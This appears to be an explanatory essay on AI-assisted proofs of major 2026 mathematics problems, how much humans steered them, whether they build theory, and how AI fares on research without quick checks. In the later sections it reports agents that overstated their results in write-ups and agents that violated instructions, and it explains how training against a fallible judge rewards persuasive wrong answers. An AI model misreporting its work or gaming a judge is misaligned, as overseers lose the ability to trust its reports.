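The mathematician Christina Pagel describes the year's division of labor as one in which the person frames the question and steers (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026). This fits the Riemann proof well, but "steering" can mean several tasks, some of which a model could take over more easily than others. The table lists these tasks separately for the three efforts with the fullest accounts.

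| | Euler with a force (August) | Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI staff, after a rumor | Alpöge |
| Choice of route | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | staff divided the groups, and the method resembles the Madrid program | Alpöge, by analogy with a simpler setting |
| Encouragement | a year of persistence by the pair | the rumor, and prompts to try diverse approaches | Alpöge kept going for six weeks |
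| Mathematical ideas | the layered ripples from Madrid, and a new variant found with models | the agents, building on published work | Alpöge's starting ideas, then Claude's chain of lifts and most of the technical work |
| Checking | Lean, then rewriting by the pair | Lean, with formalization by GPT-6 Astra | Lean, with many outside volunteers |

#### Choice of problem

People chose the problem in all three efforts. Models seem poorly equipped to choose ambitious problems because they underestimate their own chances of success. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days. An agent that acted on such forecasts would never start such an effort. But companies can get around this by spending more to try many problems at once, as OpenAI did with every open Millennium problem, and then concentrating on those that show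 progress.

#### Choice of route

The long efforts differ most from the October results in the choice of route. This was also the human contribution that took longest, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on an approach that most specialists ignored. The best evidence that models can do without this help is the unforced Euler proof from September, which OpenAI's agents found in about two days after being given the problem but no method. However, a decade of human results had already led experts to expect that blowup was the right answer.

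#### Encouragement

Encouragement from people recurs in these accounts. In August, Sumner's prompts helped Claude reach its zeta bound. In the oddest case, a false rumor was enough to start OpenAI's effort. Believing that somebody has solved a problem gives a searcher part of the assurance every olympiad contestant has that the problem can be solved. But a program can also supply encouragement, and Anthropic's second Fermat run included automatic reminders to keep going, so people's encouragement is weak evidence that such efforts will continue to need them.

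#### Mathematical ideas

Buckmaster and Alpöge both describe models that produced large parts of the mathematics, and Alpöge attributes a central idea in the Riemann proof to Claude. People contributed their ideas early in the work, and the models' ideas came late, so asking what percentage people supplied makes little sense. A direction such as Alpöge's analogy takes a few lines to state but determines what the next million lines are about.

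#### Checking

Software now does most of the checking, and the people still involved mainly confirm that the formal statement is right. AI models now check human proofs as well. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Readers using several AI models reported problems within hours, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The prize itself still depends on a slow human check, because the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

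### Has a model carried a direction for weeks by itself?

None of these cases shows a model working for weeks on an open problem without human steering. People steered the weeks-long efforts throughout, and the efforts with little steering ended within days. Alpöge and Claude worked for six weeks, but Alpöge was making choices at least until late October. OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and received new instructions during that time. The August formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem lasted 11 days with only occasional human remarks, but its agents were following a published argument.

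Elapsed time is a harsh measure of systems that work quickly and in parallel. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 100 years nonstop. Such a system may need only an afternoon for a direction that would take a person a month, in which case there is no month-long run to observe.

Cost also discourages long runs. At the pace of the Navier–Stokes effort, a month of work would use about a trillion output tokens and cost tens of millions of dollars. A company facing that cost will stop or redirect agents that have no results after a few days, as OpenAI did with the other Millennium problems. So the lack of a weeks-long autonomous effort doesn't prove that models would lose track of the work.

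This leaves the question open, because a direction is hard to stick with when there is no visible progress. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba worked for years on an unfashionable method with only partial results to encourage them. Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for a year before a month of fast progress. In each case, people judged that an approach was worth continuing before it had succeeded, and no published AI run has included such a period.

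### Does a program that people began count?

The fluid results are good evidence that AI can help with a large part of mathematical research, which is joining a program that other people started, understanding it and completing a step that its founders could not. Most mathematicians spend their careers inside such programs. The fluid results shouldn't be dismissed for finishing somebody else's program, since Wiles's proof also completed work that others had begun.

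They are weaker evidence about the size of the step. On September 7, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster's breakthrough on Euler made it look very feasible to reach Navier–Stokes blowup in the near future. OpenAI's agents started without that result, so they had further to go, but they solved a version of the Euler problem themselves along the way.

OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem that week, and they solved the one for which people had recently built a promising method, as one would expect if AI systems do best where a human research program is close to a result. The comparison between problems is not fair, because staff moved agents away from the others after the Euler proof, though over half of all tokens still went to those problems and the easier ones.

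The Riemann hypothesis counts for more, since nobody had a program that was close to proving it. The work began with an argument from an OpenAI model. Alpöge recognized it as a version of an older method, and Claude supplied further steps, so a person connected the contributions of two AI systems. OpenAI had the same argument and powerful unreleased models, and it had already set agents on the problem in September. The proof came instead from Alpöge and Claude, which suggests that his sense of where to look made a difference, although he also had access to an internal model that few other mathematicians could use.

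## Do the AI proofs build theory that others can use?

Wiles's method has mattered more to number theorists than Fermat's Last Theorem, because other people went on to use it. An AI proof can be correct and famous without being useful in this way. In 2026, Litt's main doubt became whether AI systems can build theory. That autumn's results include three good test cases: a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis itself.

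### Solving problems and building theories

In his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers distinguished mathematicians who try to understand mathematics to solve problems from those who solve problems to understand mathematics better. Gowers, a problem solver, thought that fields like his got too little respect. He argued that combinatorics also accumulates general ideas, but usually as techniques instead of grand theorems.

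One of his examples is an argument Erdős published in 1947. Suppose you join every pair among 32 points with a line and toss a coin to color each line red or blue. There are about 64.5 million ways to choose ten of the points, and the 45 lines between any ten all get the same color with probability 2⁻⁴⁴. The expected number of single-colored groups of ten is therefore about four in a million. Because this is below one, some coloring must have no such group, and the argument proves this without constructing one. Few people need this fact, but the method, which proves that something exists by choosing at random, spread through combinatorics and computer science.

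In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and he treated theorems as one means of doing so. His example was the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem, in which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mostly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want the list. Ng (2026) quotes these passages at length in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*.

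Thurston had also seen how proofs without explanation can damage a field. Early in his career he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", though many interesting questions remained. He partly blamed his own papers, which were hard to read without a background that few people had. Later, in his work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and other people built on his work.

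In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning startup, recalls an old preprint in which one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but its definitions ended up in a 700-page book by other people, and one of those definitions helped him solve a well-known problem, which made his reputation.

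These accounts suggest four tests of whether a proof builds theory:

- **New definitions:** the proof introduces a concept that makes other statements easier to express or prove.
- **General results:** some of its lemmas or methods apply well beyond the original problem.
- **Reuse:** other people have used its methods to prove something else.
- **Explanation:** a specialist can tell another specialist why it works without going through every step.

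A proof need not pass all four. Erdős's argument introduced no important definition, and it is still among the most reused ideas in combinatorics.

The reuse test is easy to misapply, because people can use a theorem without using its proof. Many papers prove results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and any correct proof, however unreadable, would make them all unconditional. That would be a large benefit, but it would come from theory that people had already built. Litt's version of the test was to wait five years and count the new results. It could not yet be applied in early December 2026, when the oldest of these three proofs had been public for two months.

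### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The critical line is the middle of the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Every zero that matters for the Riemann hypothesis lies in that strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the strip's edges that get narrower farther up. One of the proofs that OpenAI released on October 6 shows that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip's width.

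The result limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula predicts the number of primes below x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the prediction is wrong by at most about x to the power θ, ignoring smaller factors. The number of primes below 10⁸⁰ has 78 digits. A bound of 7/8 guarantees that about the first seven digits of the prediction are correct, and the Riemann hypothesis guarantees about the first 37. As x grows, the guaranteed share of the digits approaches one eighth with the new bound and one half with the Riemann hypothesis, whereas it shrank toward zero with the older methods.

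The 199-page proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among remainders. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would make primes much more common for some remainders than for others. For most of a century, number theorists could not exclude these zeros and had to allow for them in many theorems.

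Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving the weaker version without also proving the full hypothesis.

According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had long expected that a proof would require new concepts, but this one revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł pioneered some of the techniques the proof uses, so they are unusually well placed to judge what is new in it, although people may also be quick to recognize their own ideas in someone else's work.

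On this evidence, the proof fails the definitions test but does better on generality. Leech and colleagues note that it includes a new sieve, a type of tool that number theorists use to estimate how numbers are distributed. A sieve can be useful in problems unrelated to the zeta function.

Other papers soon reused the proof. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite it, but the same model wrote them, so they are weak evidence that others can use it. Leech and colleagues also point to a follow-up paper from outside the release.

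The most important reuse involved a separate proof that excluded only Siegel zeros, also in the October release. By Alpöge's account, a stronger result in the same release had already made its conclusion redundant, but the argument started his work on the Riemann hypothesis. The weaker theorem was more useful to him because of how the model had proved it.

Quanta Magazine also reported on October 19 that experts had explained the main proof in the October work, unlike other recent AI proofs. On the same day, Tao published a sketch of the argument against Siegel zeros. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) then proposed an experiment in using AI to improve people's understanding of such arguments rather than replace it.

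The experiment concerns the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers, which also appear in the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Exactly nine of them have unique factorization. In 1934 mathematicians showed that there could be at most one more, and a tenth would have forced an L-function to have a zero very close to 1, called a Siegel zero. Others ruled out the tenth by the late 1960s. This problem is a good place to study arguments against Siegel zeros because the answer is already known.

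### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a list of rules about unknowns that each take one of a fixed number of values. Every rule links two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, suppose x, y and z are hours on a 12-hour clock, and the rules are that y is five hours after x, z is three hours after y, and z is seven hours after x. Any two of these rules can hold together, but all three cannot, because the first two put z eight hours after x.

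If some choice of values satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by guessing one value, following the rules to get the others, and trying a different guess if you reach a contradiction. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard as soon as a few rules have to fail. His conjecture implies that, if each unknown can take enough values, it is NP-hard to tell lists where some choice satisfies 99% of the rules from lists where no choice satisfies more than 1%. A fast method for telling them apart would then also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

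The conjecture matters because of what other people derived from it. One result concerns the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Khot and three colleagues later showed that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more than this is NP-hard. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the conclusion to a whole class of optimization problems. The theory around the conjecture was therefore mature long before OpenAI's model proved it in October, and the proof turned these conditional results into theorems.

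Proving that a problem is NP-hard usually involves a construction that translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the construction in the AI proof is completely new. This is better evidence of theory building than anything experts have said about the quasi-Riemann proof. Constructions of this type have become standard tools before. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Madhu Sudan introduced the "long code", a very redundant way of writing down a value, which researchers used in many later hardness proofs, including the one about splitting networks.

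It is still unclear whether others will use the new construction in a similar way. Moshkovitz is only one expert, giving her opinion soon after the release, and she also complained that the paper was hard to follow. The proof is thus novel but poorly explained, and others can hardly reuse the construction until somebody describes it more clearly.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced that the written proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said three days later that the figure was a joke and that he had let the text grow because he could not produce anything readable anyway. The proof is actually about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge said he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

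He was probably right about the length. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes how volunteers tried to shrink the Lean version, which had comments in only one of its files. They found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds what that argument needs, including many well-established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Automatic tools for deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

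Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof with Claude instead, and posted two editions on November 25.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Files |
|---|---|---|
| original | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| readable edition | about 300,000 | 801 |
| compact edition | about 76,000 | 792 |

The final argument in the original took about 1.1 million lines, 15 times as many as the whole compact proof. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build the compact proof in one to two hours, while the original needed 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Jay estimates that the compact proof corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, using the 250,000-page figure. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because code and prose may not shrink at the same rate, but both are within the range of human papers.

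The overall plan of the proof is also clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides it into three parts:

1. **A bound from arithmetic.** The proof combines several weighted counts of the primes up to x and compares them with their expected values. In certain long stretches of numbers, the combined excess never rises much above the square root of x. Each stretch runs from some number Y to Y to the power 3/2 (from 10,000 to one million, for example), and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out.
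2. **Analysis.** A zero to the right of the critical line would push the excess above that limit somewhere in these stretches. There is therefore no such zero.
3. **Reflection.** The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to its left either.

The analysis and reflection use well-understood arguments. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the arithmetic bound. To prove it, the paper combines Claude's chains of theta lifts with deep results about the symmetries of numbers. Tao wrote on the day of the release that the proof appeared to use the full power of the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with highly symmetric functions. The modularity of elliptic curves, which Wiles needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, is one small part of that program.

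Mathematicians started writing explanations within a day. Rubinstein posted a 164-page working guide on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day, using Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write it. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the arithmetic bound in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, without proving it, and works through the simplest case in full.

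Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, followed on December 2 with a much shorter derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewriting. She showed that a weaker bound is enough, one that holds on average at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She also gave a simpler statement of what remains to be proved, but did not derive the key arithmetic estimate.

Twelve days after the release, people could understand how the bound implies the hypothesis, but both accounts relied largely on the Lean proof for the bound itself. Many mathematicians wanted to know more. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on December 1, hundreds of them crowded into the main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

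Any written explanation will need its own check, because Lean checks only the code. Torres summarizes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Lean had confirmed the theorem but not the written argument. Alpöge avoided this mismatch by releasing only code, but that left readers without a written explanation.

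Of the four tests, the Riemann proof has done best on generality, since it covers all Dirichlet L-functions and Alpöge expects it to extend further. The chain of theta lifts is the most promising candidate for reuse. Nobody has yet reported using it on another problem, which is unsurprising after two weeks.

### Did these proofs need new theory?

The quasi-Riemann proof is strong evidence that mathematicians can be wrong when they say a problem needs new theory, as many used to say of the great open problems. Experts had studied this one for over a century and expected it to require new concepts, but the proof is built from familiar ones.

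There is similar evidence about Claude's bound on the zeta zeros. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) proves the same bound by combining two older sources, Bombieri's paper of 2000 and work by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined them at the time, 26 years before Claude's proof. If so, the bound was within reach for much longer than Claude's argument suggests, because that argument relied on more recent papers. However, such a combination is easy to see afterwards, and nobody saw this one in those 26 years.

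The two other proofs fit this view less well. If Moshkovitz is right, the Unique Games proof did require a new construction, although a construction is less than a theory. The Riemann proof required an enormous amount of theory from the past 50 years, much of it developed without any plan to use it on the Riemann hypothesis. New theory may have been unnecessary in November 2026 only because that theory already existed. In 1970, the same problem would have needed decades of theory building first.

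The sample is also biased. If AI systems mainly combine existing ideas, they should first solve the problems that need no new concepts. More than nine in ten of the October problems have no published result from OpenAI's model, and any that need new theory are probably among these. The successes show that experts overestimated how often new theory is necessary, but not how often it is actually necessary.

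### Theorems as a stand-in for understanding

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that this harms mathematics because the real goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. A proof used to be good evidence that somebody understood something new, but a company can now produce one that no person understands.

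Bessis had made a related argument in April, before any of the three proofs. He blames mathematicians for the confusion, because they give the best jobs for hard theorems and hardly any credit for definitions or explanations. He thinks AI could destroy this reward system while barely affecting mathematics itself.

The video maker Grant Sanderson (2026) suggested a remedy in *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog. He wants mathematicians to give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", comparable to the credit they have given for proving open problems. In mathematical writing, a step is motivated if readers can see why anybody would think of trying it. The August paper on the zeta bound came with an unusually full history of its discovery, but the Riemann proof had only a brief timeline.

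Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who study the philosophy of mathematics, take the argument furthest in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof must give people insight and be something they can share and understand. On this definition, the Riemann hypothesis does not yet have a proof. Awkwardly, the AI's argument could become a proof next year without any change to its steps. The definition also casts doubt on some human work, such as the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Few people, if any, have ever understood all 15,000 pages of it, yet most mathematicians accept the result as proved.

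The medalists' weaker claim holds up better. The Riemann proof is machine-checked but offers no explanation, so certainty is plainly no guide to explanation. Their claim is less convincing for the quasi-Riemann proof, from which specialists learned about connections between their own techniques within two weeks. In that case solving a famous problem did lead to understanding, although the experts had to work to extract it.

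All three proofs fall short of what Bessis values most, since nobody has credited any of them with a definition that other people have adopted. Even the chain of theta lifts, by Alpöge's description, extends an analogy with Stepanov's method, a line of thought that people began. This is the best support for Litt's claim that models are weaker at theory building than at proving things, but it is not conclusive, because people had asked the models to settle particular statements. Rewarding a system for reaching a given theorem does little to encourage a search for better mathematical language, and nobody has reported a comparable effort that asked a model to look for it.

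### Will theory follow once people digest the proofs?

On November 20 Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The unforced Euler proof came first because people can read it. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy but still needs a proper professional write-up, and the Riemann proof came last. He expected digesting it to take some time, though he noted that having a human author to ask helps. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the proof, ended their statement by looking forward to work that explains its new ideas.

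Theory building may come after a proof, and from someone other than whoever found it. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT make this later work part of a plan for the profession. They expect mathematicians to interpret and synthesize what AI produces, choose which questions matter, and clean up the existing literature. They concede that AI may eventually become better than people at formulating questions too, but argue that the purpose of mathematics is to expand human knowledge, not just to produce more theorems.

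The zeta bound from August is the best evidence for their optimism, since its main argument is short enough to understand. Youness Lamzouri had a new proof of the two-thirds result by September. In October a paper by Knausgård raised the share of zeros that are simple and on the line to 67.35%, and showed that more than 83.9% of the zeros are distinct. Ye's version appeared in November, as did *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), which cites both Lamzouri and Knausgård. Reproving a result and slightly improving its numbers is modest reuse, but mathematicians normally do this with a new idea in its first few months, and here the idea came from a model.

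The Riemann proof is harder to digest because only a few specialists know both the Langlands program and classical prime-counting methods well enough to follow the whole argument. This would be true even if a person had written it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and author Kit Yates (2026) calls the proof possibly mathematics' "Move 37", after a move in Go that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 and that professionals at first took for a mistake. Go players went on to learn a great deal from programs that could not explain their moves, partly because they could try a new move in their next game, while a number theorist may need years of study before trying a theta lift.

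De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI will leave mathematics "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. For the three proofs here, the answer depends on whether anyone finds them worth studying. Thurston's experience with foliations is a warning, because people left that field while it still had good questions, thinking someone else would answer them first. OpenAI released 722 papers at once, and a young mathematician who spends a year explaining one of them may earn less credit than the model's owner got for posting it. Sanderson's proposal is meant to change this. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly want universities to consider talks, discussion and mentoring as well as papers when hiring.

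AI systems may also do much of the work of making proofs understandable. Sernau and his colleagues published their rewrite of the Riemann proof within five days, and Claude did part of the rewriting. The compact edition is designed more for checking by the kernel than for reading. The readable edition is four times as long because it has a clearer structure, documentation and a navigation guide. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from three companies' models, still had thirteen gaps on November 22, all in the part of the argument most likely to contain something new.

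## Does the success carry over to research that nothing quickly checks?

Independent checkers confirmed the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, but mathematicians may need years to find out which of its ideas are worth reusing. In most other fields, researchers have no quick check and can only judge results slowly. When AI systems tried research tasks without a quick check in 2026, they did much worse than in mathematics, although their results were improving.

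### Why mathematics is a favorable case

Terence Tao argued in October 2026 that mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs can be checked objectively, the work is digital, and models can learn from a large body of good data. Digital work lets an agent try an idea without a laboratory, and a company can run a thousand agents at once. The data are good because most published theorems are correct and textbooks often explain the same result several times at different levels.

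Verification helps both when a model searches for an answer and when developers train it. Suppose a model's attempts at a hard theorem are right 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts is right is 99%, and Lean will identify it. If the field has no proof checker, the only judge might be an expert who accepts nine in ten right attempts and one in ten wrong ones. The expert would accept about 54 of the 500 attempts, of which four or five would be right, so an accepted attempt picked at random would have a one-in-twelve chance of being right.

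Training has the same problem, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward. Lean rewards only correct attempts, whereas eleven in twelve of this expert's rewards go to wrong attempts that look right, so the model mostly learns to be persuasive.

Slow judgment also makes training harder. A developer who used Litt's five-year test of new ideas as a reward would get two rounds of feedback in a decade.

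AI models can succeed at long tasks without a check at every step, however. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A player makes hundreds of decisions in a run, and an early mistake may not matter until much later. But each run ends in a clear win or loss, and starting another is easy, neither of which is usually true of research.

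### Inventing a method and writing a paper

Machine-learning research is a useful test case because it shares some of the advantages of mathematics, such as digital work and a large literature, but its ideas are slower and more expensive to check. To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind, InnovationEval. Epoch AI asked agents to discover a training technique that would improve a model as much as the one in a recent human paper they had never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

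OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had raised a test score from 40 to 60, the agents would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. That would be harder to do with a theorem in Lean, where an incomplete proof does not compile.

In this case, the agents could measure how much a method helped by doing a training run, but they had no cheap way to check. If a trial run cost $25, a budget of $5,000 would pay for 200 trials, fewer than the 650 ideas Claude tried in its first session on the zeta function without finding one that worked. Cost may therefore explain part of the agents' failure, but so may a shortage of good ideas to test.

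The comparison was demanding because researchers publish the methods that worked, and many competent researchers with the same budget would not have matched the published one. Epoch AI also used only one human method in this round, so the percentages could be quite different with another.

Any test of invention also becomes invalid once the invention enters the models' training data. Two newer models had already been trained on text about the human method. They did better than the other two but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that carrying out the research was hard even with that training.

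Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by taking two research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could neither recall the answers nor find them online. The agents ran on OpenClaw and Codex, two general-purpose programs that give a model tools, and the researchers avoided tailoring either program to the questions. The people who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

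The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. The researchers also read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents had violated instructions and repeated some mistakes.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. An agent whose papers were good enough half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. NeurIPS has rejected roughly three in four submissions in recent years, so two papers written by people would often both be rejected too. The reviewers knew the questions better than anyone else, but they had already answered them in their own way, which may have made them harder to convince. Where the agents failed is more informative than the number of rejections. They managed the work that could be checked by running a program, but fell short where somebody had to decide whether the result was worth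 publishing.

### Work that only colleagues can judge

METR included tasks with no mechanical score in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in its title that capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, the kind of work METR does, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

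The second result matters because it concerns judging arguments rather than producing them. Where no proof checker exists, developers could in principle use a model as the judge, to select the best of many attempts and to supply rewards in training. A model that grades arguments worse than people do would be a poor substitute for a proof checker like Lean.

However, models were getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the work of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating and the finding that none of the designs were useful can both be true if METR's bar is lower than what its staff would want to use. The ratings show that models improved but not how fast, since nobody knows how far apart the grades are. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

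Epoch AI ran a broader test by giving models its own employees' work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to have AI do his job, and it failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI then expanded his experiment to 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and gave them to six models. Its staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to human work.

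*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In Hong's November update, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A model can earn 82% of the credit without fully completing any task. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. With a reliable checker, the model could find the missing requirements and try again, as agents do in Lean. Without a checker, it has to notice what is missing itself, and Hong found that models prefer their own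 output to better work by people.

The two rounds also suggest that benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well a model does this kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index but did no better on Epoch AI's tasks, assuming the grading stayed the same. It roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index but did far worse on the tasks.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

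METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best evidence that AI systems can speed up a research organization considerably. We would not expect this if they were bad at every kind of research that lacks a quick check.

For the estimate reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

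METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

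Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an illusion. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, other causes would have raised it from 1 to 1.2 and AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of 1.67.

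That is a large effect, but it does not require AI systems with good research judgment. If progress depended only on researchers' working time, AI could raise the pace to 1.67 times the old rate by taking over 40% of the work, because the remaining 60% would take 60% as long. By the same calculation, AI would need to take over 23% of the work to reach 1.3 times the old rate, and 67% to reach three times. Writing code and running experiments could make up that share, and agents did both well in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The calculation leaves out computing power, which also limits how fast a company can test ideas.

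Outsiders can check little of this. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. According to METR, Anthropic described its many redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Naam called the redactions irresponsible because Anthropic itself says that AI may soon double its pace of progress.

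Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, though, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. There is also no quick way to check whether AI is speeding up a company. Volunteers confirmed a proof of 17 million lines within a day, but after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was unsure whether the company's pace had risen by 30% or by 200%.

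### What believers and skeptics infer

Some people take the mathematical results as a sign of general ability. One argument is that OpenAI, according to Wei, used general-purpose training for the 2025 olympiad, so the same training could work in other subjects. The improvement on METR's evaluation-design task and Claude Fable 5.2's high score on Epoch AI's tasks fit this view, since nobody can score either kind of work automatically.

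A second argument is that if models learn to judge work well, fields without a proof checker will acquire something close to one. The example with 500 attempts shows how good the models would have to be. When 1% of attempts are right, a judge that accepts 90% of those must accept fewer than 1% of the wrong ones for most of what it accepts to be right. The expert in that example accepted 10% of the wrong ones, so an AI judge would have to accept wrong attempts less than a tenth as often as a fairly good human judge. METR's models were still worse than people at scoring arguments.

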